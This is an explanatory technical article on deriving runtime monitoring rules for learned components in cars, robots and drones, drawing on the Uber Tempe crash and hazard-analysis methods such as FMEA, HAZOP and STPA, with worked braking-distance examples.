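# Deriving runtime monitoring rules for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

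## What a runtime monitor does and why learned components need one

A *runtime monitor* is a separate mechanism that checks a system while it operates and triggers a response when the system breaks a rule. Aircraft and process-control systems have had such mechanisms for decades. They matter more now that engineers put *learned components* into cars, surgical robots and drones. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. In safety-critical engineering, the monitor's rules come from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm.

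A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates what such rules have to catch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

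According to the NTSB's full accident report, the software first labelled her a vehicle, based on radar data. It then used data from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to relabel her as "other", a vehicle, "other" again and finally a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the design allowed, and the software waited another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The audible alert to the human operator came 0.2 seconds before impact.

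The system reported no sensor or system failure during the whole trip. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong output delivered with no error signal. Other software can detect a cut cable or a stopped program from signs such as missing data or an error code, but a wrong label has the same form as a right one.

The software was only part of the problem. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The design made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, the kind of gap a hazard analysis is meant to find. Even so, engineers now have to use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that no other method supplies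 this information in settings as uncontrolled as a street.

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. In this case, the hazard is a car moving towards a person with too little road left to stop. A *failure mode* is a way a component can fail to do its job, such as losing an object's history whenever the object's label changes. A *monitoring rule* pairs a condition on observable quantities with the response to take when the condition is not met. The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour or safe state that the system then switches to.

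Suppose Uber's car had a rule to brake for any object, whatever its label, that was moving towards the car's lane and was almost within braking distance. At 44.6 mph (about 20 m/s) and the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², the braking distance v²/2a is roughly 28 m. The system also limited how abruptly braking could build up, which increases the distance to 42 m. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 m away. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away, and no permitted braking could have stopped it in time.

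Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which was close to this rule. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations are the manufacturer's own and assume ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but the margin is large.

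### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Engineers usually assure safety-critical software by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code and testing the code against it. With a learned component, this procedure fails at the first step. The component's specification is its training data, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and it always has gaps because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety in the gaps depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. Engineers can't write a conventional specification instead, because nobody knows how to define in terms of pixels when a picture contains a car. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine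 Learning* that engineers choose learned components mostly because they can't write such a specification.

Exhaustive testing is also infeasible. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera would record, but there are still far too many meaningful images to test more than a sample.

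Samples are weak evidence about rare events. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. Even if all those trips were alike, independent and free of the failure in question, the usual statistical bound, three divided by the number of trials, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure occurs less than once in about 17,000 trips. Conditions also change. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Training adds to the problem by accepting more mistakes on rare cases to lower the average error.

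Engineers can collect unfamiliar situations and test a learned component on them. They have to assume that these resemble the unfamiliar situations the component will meet in use, and according to the National Academies' report, nobody can check that assumption before deployment. Mathematical proof does not remove this uncertainty either, because the methods the report reviews certify robustness against narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

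It would help if the component at least signalled its own doubt. Most classifiers do produce a confidence score. The network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 8 for "vehicle", 2 for "bicycle" and 1 for "pedestrian" become 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The formula compares the classes only with one another, and the results add up to 100% even for an input that belongs to none of them. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network's training categories don't include dogs. The network has no correct class to choose, but the formula can still assign a high percentage to one of the wrong ones.

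Better measures of uncertainty exist, and Ferreira and colleagues concede that, in theory, a monitor would need only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. But they found the provably accurate methods too slow for real-time use, and the approximations either still too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

### A simple mechanism over a complex one

Before neural networks came along, engineers already had a way to use components they could not fully verify. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller that performs very well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, which uses the control laws of the older 747, runs alongside it and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier, simpler design.

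The general form of this idea is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides it into a primary controller that may not be fully verified, a backup controller that continuously computes a safe command, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers. The monitor watches the plant, meaning the physical machine or process under control. In the version that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes, the monitor transfers control to the backup as soon as the plant could leave its safe region within the next update period, because waiting another period could be too late.

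The safe region may contain only states from which the backup can still prevent harm, so it has to be smaller than the set of states in which no harm has happened yet. In Tempe, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had not hit anyone, but it was already too late for its permitted braking to help. A monitor therefore needs a *safety margin*, the distance between the point where it acts and the point where the hazard begins. It also needs one when the fallback is a person. Uber relied on the operator to take over in emergencies, and 0.2 seconds was not enough time for her to do so.

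Comparing a learned component's output with that of a second copy won't catch a mislabeled image, because both copies will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues more generally that replication leaves a system open to correlated faults and design faults, both common in learned components, so the redundancy has to come from a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor.

This approach appeals to assessors because most of the proof can concern the simple parts. Practice varies, however. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes one school that heavily verifies the monitor, the switching logic and the backup, and another that makes no assumption about whether the backup has been verified. Testing the learned component is still useful. In the scheme described in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), tests before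 deployment supply the failure modes and thresholds that the monitor later uses.

### What the monitor can observe

Simplex was first developed for controllers, and it is weaker when the learned component handles perception. A traditional monitor checks the system's decisions, but Ferreira and colleagues observe that it often assumes the perception software describes the surroundings correctly. The errors a monitor can catch therefore depend on what it observes. A monitor that relied on Uber's own path predictions would have found the road ahead clear until the last moments.

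A runtime monitor can check the component's inputs. Simple image statistics reveal a defective sensor, poor light or water droplets on a lens, but not an unfamiliar kind of object. The monitor can also check values inside the network, comparing the pattern of active neurons with patterns from training. These values contain much information about how the network has interpreted an image. But researchers have not settled which layer to watch, and Dario and colleagues object that a rule about neuron values is opaque from a system-safety standpoint. This is one reason some monitors learn their criteria statistically.

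Outputs are easier to interpret. A label that flips or an object that vanishes between frames is suspicious regardless of how the network works internally. In Tempe, the label alternated several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, while there was still time to brake. Other sensors offer a partly independent view, as Volvo's own radar and camera would have done.

Finally, a monitor can use the state of the system and its environment, such as speed, position and weather, to check that the system is still inside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which its designers meant it to work. Uber had a check of this sort, since operators could engage the system only on a mapped route, but the crash happened on such a route.

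Having a monitor does not guarantee safety, as a current US investigation shows. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system, relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. Its "degradation detection system", in effect a runtime monitor, is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In one of them, a car struck and killed a woman who had got out to direct traffic around vehicles that had already crashed in blinding sun, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

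In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the monitor either missed the condition or warned only immediately before the collision. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. The regulator has not yet ruled that there is a defect, and its inquiry was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer the agency's information request. That request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks how much time passes between the first appearance of an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the disengagement. A monitoring rule has to set these intervals in advance, which requires knowing which hazard the rule guards against and how quickly that hazard develops.

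### From hazard to rule

Three methods of hazard analysis recur in this work. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) produces a table that lists each failure mode of a component with its causes, effects and controls. For a pedestrian detector, one row might list "person labelled as bicycle" as the failure mode and a wrong prediction of the person's path as its effect.

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function of a system. When the team applies "late" to "report the obstacle's position", it has to ask what happens if the report arrives after the last moment for braking.

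*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard when a controller gives, withholds or mistimes them in a particular context. It can find dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, such as Uber's one-second delay before braking. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that developers of products with learned components seldom use such methods, and attributes this to the labour involved and the need for experienced safety engineers.

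The work proceeds from the analysis through a hazard, a condition, a rule, a threshold, a response and a test. Ferreira and colleagues give an example that starts from a HAZOP-type analysis of a mobile industrial robot. The hazard is that the robot comes too close to a person to stop in time. The condition compares two quantities the robot can measure or compute: the distance to the nearest obstacle, according to a laser, and the robot's own braking distance. The rule requires the robot to act when the distance to the obstacle is no longer safely larger than the braking distance. The threshold sets the required margin, with an allowance for sensor error and reaction time. The response might be a full stop, which engineers could test by feeding the robot false laser readings to see whether it still stops.

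For this robot, turning the hazard into a condition is easy because a laser reading is already a distance. This is harder for a car's automatic braking system, which must stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot reliably tell the two apart, and a car that stops for everything is useless on a road. Camera pixels contain the information needed to distinguish them, but no one can write a collision rule over raw pixel values. The condition therefore has to refer to the learned component itself, through its inputs, internal values or outputs.

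## Choosing and carrying out the hazard analysis

The main difference between FMEA, HAZOP and STPA is that engineers start from a part in FMEA, a function in HAZOP and the losses they want to prevent in STPA. Many teams use more than one method, and there are good reasons to do so for a learned component. Teams in the car industry usually start with FMEA, which is the most common risk analysis method there according to AIAG (2019), the trade association that publishes the industry's FMEA handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA.

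The example here is a pedestrian detector in a car that drives in cities. It is a neural network that receives camera images and outputs a list of the people ahead 20 times a second, with a class and a position for each person.

### An FMEA of the detector

Whether something counts as a cause, failure mode or effect in an FMEA depends on the system level being analysed. A missed pedestrian is a failure mode of the detector, but it is also a cause of failure in the software that plans the car's path and an effect of poor training data. The handbook avoids confusion by fixing one "focus element", as Barsalou explains in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). The failure mode belongs to the focus element, the effect to the next level up and the cause to the next level down. Here the focus element is the detector, the level above is the car, and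 the level below includes the training data, the camera and the processor.

A team from several departments then gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, from 1 (hardly anyone would notice) to 10 (danger to a person without warning). Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how well the existing checks catch the cause or the failure mode, rated on a reversed scale where 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. The ratings in this table are illustrative.

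| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Training data contain few people in dark clothing at night | Car does not brake for a person | 10 | 5 | 6 | 300 |
| False object | A poster or reflection resembles a person | Car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may run into it | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| Wrong class | Training data contain few people pushing bicycles | Car predicts the wrong path and does not brake in time | 10 | 5 | 5 | 250 |
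| Wrong position | A knock has turned the camera slightly | Car stops too close and may touch the person at low speed | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Late output | Other software overloads the processor | Car brakes a few tenths of a second late | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Flickering output | Confidence score hovers around the reporting threshold | Tracking software keeps losing the person's history and predicts the wrong path | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |

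The last column is the *risk priority number* (RPN), the product of the three ratings. For the missed object it is 10 × 5 × 6 = 300, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

Severity scores can also depend on the vehicle's speed. The 7 for a false object assumes city speeds. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) gives a 9 to phantom pedestrians on a highway, because an emergency manoeuvre at that speed can cause a severe accident.

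The cause column is less reliable, because nobody can trace a missed pedestrian back through millions of network parameters the way an engineer can trace a dead sensor to a broken solder joint. Pitale and colleagues count this among the basic limits of FMEA for neural networks. A cause such as "few people in dark clothing" is therefore a hypothesis, and engineers should test it by running the detector on images of people in dark clothing before spending money on the remedy.

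Occurrence is harder still to rate. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, suggests basing it on validation data, so that 94% accuracy becomes a failure rate of about 6%, but this would be misleading for this detector. At 20 frames a second, a 6% error rate means more than one wrong frame every second, and most of those errors do no harm because the next frame corrects them. The dangerous case is a run of wrong frames while someone is stepping into the road. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing AI components in driving automation, sets its requirements as upper bounds on how often hazardous patterns of error may occur. The first row of the table would be more useful if it read "misses the same person for half a second or longer".

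A real worksheet can have hundreds of rows, and some researchers now use language models for part of the work. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) describes a method in which a general-purpose model drafts the worksheet, including the ratings, from an architecture diagram, and a person then checks it. This may speed up the listing of failure modes, but it can't supply the missing evidence on how often they occur.

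### The trouble with multiplying

Teams work through the highest RPNs first and stop when time or money runs out, so the order matters. In the table, the false object ranks well above the flickering output, although flickering of this kind contributed to the death in Tempe and a false alarm at city speed usually only dents a bumper. Flickering ranks lower because engineers can easily find it by counting label changes in recorded drives, which gives it a low detection rating. When the ratings are multiplied, that low rating offsets the high severity.

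Barsalou shows that very different faults can have the same RPN. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 give an RPN of 120, and so do ratings of 2, 6 and 10, which describe a fault that customers would barely notice and no check would find. Some customers make the problem worse by requiring suppliers to act when the RPN exceeds a threshold, a practice Barsalou advises against. In a presentation of the new handbook, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019) illustrates the problem with an RPN of 80, which 21 different combinations of ratings produce, from 4 × 4 × 5 to 10 × 8 × 1. A more basic objection is that the ratings are ranks, and a severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5 in any sense that would justify multiplying it.

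The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with *Action Priority*, which ranks actions and does not measure risk. A lookup table assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 possible combinations, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The flickering output and the wrong position (9, 3, 7) are both High, and Barsalou's unnoticeable fault is Low. For a High rating, the team must improve the design or write down a strong reason why the current controls are enough. For a Medium rating it should do one or the other, and for a Low rating it may leave things as they are.

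Switching to Action Priority does not necessarily reduce the work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that acting on every High and Medium row required as many actions as an RPN threshold of 100, while acting only on High rows required fewer. Real worksheets don't contain random ratings, so the result is only a rough guide.

For runtime monitors, the handbook's supplement *FMEA for monitoring and system response* (FMEA-MSR) matters more. The detection rating in an ordinary design FMEA concerns tests before the product goes on sale. In the supplement, according to the training firm Quality Training Portal, a frequency rating replaces occurrence and a monitoring rating replaces detection. The team then considers whether the system can detect the failure while the customer is driving, and whether its response removes the effect or makes it less severe. This deserves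 a separate worksheet because a silent failure can look well controlled in the design FMEA even if the car has no protection against it on the road. The flickering output, for example, has an excellent detection rating of 2 because engineers can find it in recordings. But a car with no check on label changes would not detect it while driving, so its monitoring rating should be close to 10.

The supplement now also appears outside the handbook. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the American FMEA standard, includes it, and VDA QMC's *VDA TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), a guide to choosing between risk analysis methods, has a separate entry for it.

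### When the system has no separate detector

An end-to-end driving model is harder to analyze than a pedestrian detector because it turns camera images directly into a planned path, with no list of pedestrians in between for engineers to examine. Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia wrote an FMEA for such a model. They assembled a reference design from published research models, mainly GAIA-2 and GenAD, and divided it into blocks such as the training data, the part that handles motion over time and the path planner. They then matched each AI failure to a traditional guide word, such as "incorrect value" for hallucination.

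The paper's worksheet has eight failure modes with RPNs between 80 and 252. Phantom obstacles, which appear when engineers reduce the network's numerical precision to fit it onto car hardware, share the top score with wrong predictions of how other road users will move, for instance in a snowstorm. Outdated training data, with no e-scooters in it, comes next at 216. A planner that orders physically impossible manoeuvres, such as a 90-degree turn at highway speed, scores only 150 despite a severity of 10. It ranks below less severe failures because the paper still multiplies ratings, a practice the handbook gave up six years earlier.

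The mitigations lower all eight RPNs, the highest from 252 to 63, entirely by reducing the detection rating to 1 in every row. These ratings are expert judgement, and the paper reports no experiment to support them. A 1 means near-certain detection, which is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses that Ferreira and colleagues found in practical uncertainty estimates. The reduced RPNs are therefore better treated as targets, but the failure modes are a good starting list for anyone analysing a similar model.

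### An FMEA of the development process

The worksheets so far describe a component in operation. Engineers can also apply FMEA to the process that produces the component, as factories have long done with welding or assembly. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues do this for machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing field feedback, and list 37 things that can go wrong, each with a known remedy.

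In the operational FMEA, the missed pedestrian in dark clothing is a detector failure caused by too few such examples in the training data. In the process FMEA, the failure is incomplete data collection, and the control is to sample diverse scenes, including rare events. Other rows cover data that arrive so late that the season has changed, a test set that is not independent of the training set, and reliance on a single performance figure. Controls include automatic checks of data formats, cross-validation, independent test data and records of every transformation.

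Almost none of these controls could serve as a monitoring rule, because they apply to steps of development and are complete before the car leaves the factory. The exceptions come at the end of the process, where Schmitt and colleagues recommend logging predictions and raising alerts, watching for data drift, tracking safety indicators against a set range, and keeping a way to return to an earlier software version. But a drift alarm compares statistics over many predictions. The manufacturer might learn from it in March that the detector has been getting worse since January, but it would be too slow to protect a person 30 metres ahead of the car.

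A few of the data checks could also run in the vehicle, though. Schmitt and colleagues keep bad recordings out of the training set by comparing sensor readings with stored baselines to find dirty lenses, and lidar with stereo cameras to find misalignment. The same comparisons would work on the road, where they could detect the knocked camera that causes the failure in the "wrong position" row.

The process FMEA also gives little information about which errors are dangerous, since that depends on the car and the street. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same team, adds a "Step Zero" in which developers define the problem and carry out a system-level hazard analysis before anything else. It also adds severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. An assessor will probably want to see both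 worksheets, but the monitoring rules will come mostly from the operational one and from the system-level analysis.

### HAZOP: deviations from a function

For a HAZOP of the detector, the team can state its function as "report the class and position of each person ahead". Several guide words then produce failure modes already in the FMEA table. For example, "no" gives the missed object and "late" gives the late output.

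Other guide words lead the team to hazards in which the detector has not failed, so an FMEA that lists only detector failures would miss them. "More" leads the team to consider more people than usual. For example, two school classes get off a bus and the detector correctly reports all 60 children, but the planning software has room for only 40 objects and drops the rest. "Early" suggests a report that comes too soon. For example, the detector reports a person after a single frame, when the classification is correct but the position is still uncertain, and the car swerves.

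In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied a version of HAZOP for computer systems to MammoBot, a research prototype robot with two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is intended for patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the position themselves, and staff can't support them because of the radiation. The robot estimates the patient's posture using thermal sensors. The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives to draw the procedure as a diagram of actions and decisions. They then applied five guide words to each action and decision, wherever the words made sense: omission, commission (doing something uncalled for), early, late and value.

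The results are specific enough to build on. One hazard listed under "early" is that the system records a posture while the patient is still moving, and the proposed remedy is to accept a posture only after it has been stable over several frames. Under "commission", the hazard is that the robot releases a patient who is still leaning on its arms. One decision can flip back and forth when its inputs are noisy, like the flickering detector. The researchers propose requiring several consistent consecutive evaluations before acting on it. They found timing problems especially prominent where the radiographer, the patient and the robot have to coordinate.

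### STPA: unsafe commands

Barsalou mentions a known weakness of FMEA: it does not consider failures that arise from several events together. STPA deals with this by starting from losses and hazards and working back to their causes. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out the scenarios that would lead to them, and derive safety requirements.

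For the car, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard, as in Tempe, is having too little road left to stop. In the control structure, the planning software commands the brakes. The detector gives the planner information about the road but issues no commands, so the analysis focuses on how the planner's "brake" command can be unsafe.

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
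| Not given | Planner does not brake while a person is walking towards the lane |
| Given | Planner brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Wrong time | Planner brakes after the last moment at which the car could still stop |
| Wrong duration | Planner releases the brakes when a parked van hides the person from the camera |

The next step is to find out why each of these might happen, and here STPA goes beyond the FMEA table. For the "wrong time" row, suppose the detector reports a person immediately and correctly. The tracking software waits for ten consistent frames, or 0.5 seconds, before passing the report on. The planner waits another second to suppress false alarms, as Uber's did. The brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold. Every part meets its specification, but together they take 1.8 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 25 m in that time and needs another 14 m to stop at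 7 m/s². If a person stepped out 30 m ahead, the car would hit them at about 40 km/h. Without the two waiting periods, it would stop in 18 m.

The parked van example is similar. The camera can't see the person, so the detector correctly reports nobody, and the planner follows its specification when it releases the brakes for an empty road. No component has failed, so the analyst has no failure mode to enter in a worksheet.

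Stefanakos and colleagues found the same pattern around the mammography robot. They applied STPA to the actions of radiographers and patients and identified 35 unsafe control actions. They also listed seven common errors that can happen at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much or misreading a status display. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing. One original requirement was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second, but a robot that met it could move a patient who was not ready. In the revised version, the time limit applies only once initialisation is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready.

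The researchers tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One of the new ones is already almost a monitoring rule, because it keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. However, the analysis rests on a modelled procedure and expert opinion, and nobody has yet measured whether the new requirements prevent harm in a clinic.

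STPA needs a control structure, and a neural network has no obvious one inside. For end-to-end driving, *UniSTPA* (2025) therefore models perception, navigation, prediction and planning as separate modules within the network and looks for unsafe control actions within and between them. It also extends the analysis over five phases, from gathering information to deployment.

For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the system's mission into phases instead of dividing the network. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest, keeping at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. They split the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and tested obstacle avoidance under increasing disturbance. The baseline and each of the tests they illustrate used 20 flights.

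With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded in every flight in still air and in a 2.25 m/s wind. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. In still air, replacing the tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

In still air with one tree, the drone reached its goal every time but sometimes came closer to the tree than 0.25 m. A test that counted only arrivals would have missed these violations. The researchers caught them in the analysis because they had written down the minimum separation as a safety constraint before they started.

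These results do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. The drone broke its separation rule in still air and failed one flight in 20 at 4.5 m/s. Even after 20 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, by the bound applied earlier to Uber's test drives. The researchers added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

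### Monitor or design change

By this point a team has a long list of findings, and a monitor can address only some of them. It can help if something measurable reveals the problem during operation, enough time remains to act, and the fallback is safer than carrying on. If any of these conditions is not met, the team has to change the design.

Late output meets all three conditions because each result can carry a time stamp, a simple timer can detect when the next one is overdue, and the car can slow down. The knocked camera also meets them if a second sensor measures distance independently.

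The accumulated delays call for a design change rather than a monitor. A monitor could add up the waiting times, but it would raise the alarm too late. The remedy is a time budget for the whole chain from camera to brakes, which the designers divide among the parts. The parked van also calls for a design change, so that the planner keeps a record for a few seconds that someone was there.

False objects are hard to handle because the usual fallback, braking, is the harm they cause. A monitor that brakes whenever the detector seems unreliable would cause more unnecessary braking. It is better to make the detector or the planner more discriminating, for example by requiring radar to confirm an object before the car brakes hard. This makes missed objects more likely, so the team has to consider the rows for false and missed objects together.

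Many findings need both a design change and a runtime monitor. More training images of people in dark clothing will reduce the number of missed pedestrians, but no data set can guarantee that none remain, so a check with a different kind of sensor is still worthwhile. For flickering output, the design can be changed to keep a person's history when the label changes, and a monitor can detect labels that change too often. Senczyszyn and colleagues sort their results in this way, making the wind limit an operating bound that a monitor can enforce and addressing the weakness in strong wind through further training.

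The eight failure modes in the Nvidia worksheet divide in a similar way. Pitale and colleagues assign five to checks during operation. These include phantom obstacles, which they hope to detect from the model's uncertainty, and impossible manoeuvres, which they test against the physics of the vehicle. They send the other three (outdated data, corrupted data and features lost through reduced precision) back to the developers, because a car on the road can do little about them.

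The monitor a team chooses is a new controller in the system, so it needs its own hazard analysis. Like the planner's, its "brake" command can be missing, unnecessary, late or too short. It can also conflict with the planner's command, as Volvo's emergency braking could have done in Tempe. An analyst who drew both controllers in one diagram would have had to decide which had priority.

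## Turning a hazard into a rule the system can check

Once a team decides that a hazard needs a monitor, it has to turn a sentence such as "the car has too little road left to stop" into a comparison between numbers. There is no settled way to do this for learned components. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for such components or traces them back to the safety of the whole system. Researchers have worked out the procedure in more detail for robots, using rules about distances, speeds and positions.

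### A braking rule, step by step

As an illustration with round figures, suppose a car is driving through a city at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It has a learned pedestrian detector and a separate runtime monitor with its own lidar.

The team first states the safety property that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches an object in its path. This property does not specify which component might cause a violation, so one rule can cover a missed pedestrian, a misclassified object and a label that keeps changing.

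No sensor measures whether the car can stop, so the team next names quantities that the monitor can observe. The car can measure its speed v and the distance d to the nearest object ahead, and brake tests give its reaction time t and its deceleration a. The team leaves out whether the object is a person, since "pedestrian", unlike a distance, is what Shahbeigi and Hawkins call an inherently unspecifiable concept. As a result, the car will also brake for some objects it could safely drive over, such as an empty cardboard box.

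The third step is to find the boundary of the hazard, which is the distance at which the car can only just stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car travels 4.2 m before it starts braking and another 13.8 m while braking, or 18 m in all.

A rule that fired at 18 m would work only if every figure were exact, so the team adds a safety margin. Suppose the monitor checks the distance 20 times a second, so the car travels 0.7 m between checks. The lidar reading may be wrong by 1 m. A person walking towards the car at 1.4 m/s covers 3.2 m in the 2.3 seconds the car needs to stop. These distances add up to 4.9 m, which the team rounds up to 5 m, so the rule fires at 23 m.

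The team then chooses the response, in this case full braking, and checks that it can finish in time. The 0.3 s must cover the lidar's measurement, the monitor's computation, the message to the brakes and the build-up of brake pressure. The table shows what happens if a slower sensor adds 0.2 s, or if a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s².

| Conditions | Reaction time | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Rule fires at |
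|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 18 m | 23 m |
| Dry road, slower sensor | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 21 m | 26 m |
| Wet road | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 28 m | 33 m |
| Wet road, slower sensor | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 31 m | 36 m |

The table keeps the margin at 5 m for simplicity. Strictly, the margin should be 2 m larger on the wet road, because the car takes 1.5 seconds longer to stop and an approaching person covers another 2 m in that time.

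A fixed threshold of 23 m would be dangerous in the rain, because the car would still be moving at about 23 km/h when it hit a person standing in the road. A fixed threshold of 36 m would cover all four cases, but on a dry road the car would brake hard for people well before it needed to. It is better for the monitor to compute the threshold from the current speed and road condition, and to assume a wet road when it has no reliable information. At 30 km/h on a dry road, the rule would then fire at about 12 m. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* takes a similar approach to a whole vehicle, analysing each hazard in a particular operating mode and environment.

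The time check can also show that the rule is not enough. Suppose the lidar reliably detects a person in dark clothing only up to 30 m away. On a wet road with the slower sensor, the rule would have to trigger at 36 m, which is beyond that range. The team then needs a second rule that limits the car to 44 km/h in these conditions.

No margin helps if a person steps out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead. The monitor triggers at once, but the car still hits the person at about 33 km/h. To stop in time, the car would already have to be travelling at 39 km/h or less.

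### How SMOF derives rules

The car in the example has one hazard and one response, but a working robot has many of each, and they interact. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers typically write the rules for such robots ad hoc, and existing monitors have very few responses, such as permanently cutting the power. The laboratory developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to derive rules systematically and to use temporary responses.

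SMOF starts from a version of HAZOP described in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). The analyst draws the robot's task in UML, a standard notation for software design, and applies guide words to each element of the diagrams. Masson's doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), gives an example from an airport robot. Applying the guide word "other than" to the message "load map" produces a deviation in which the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot might then drive into a prohibited zone. The hazard becomes the requirement that the robot must not enter a prohibited zone, which the monitor can check by measuring the distance to the zone.

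SMOF calls such a requirement a *safety invariant*, a condition that must hold at all times. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) illustrate it in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* with a robot that must not exceed 3 m/s, because they assume that harm is inevitable above that speed. Their monitor applies the emergency brake at 2 m/s. If the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², it could reach 3 m/s half a second later, so the monitor and the brakes have to take effect sooner than that.

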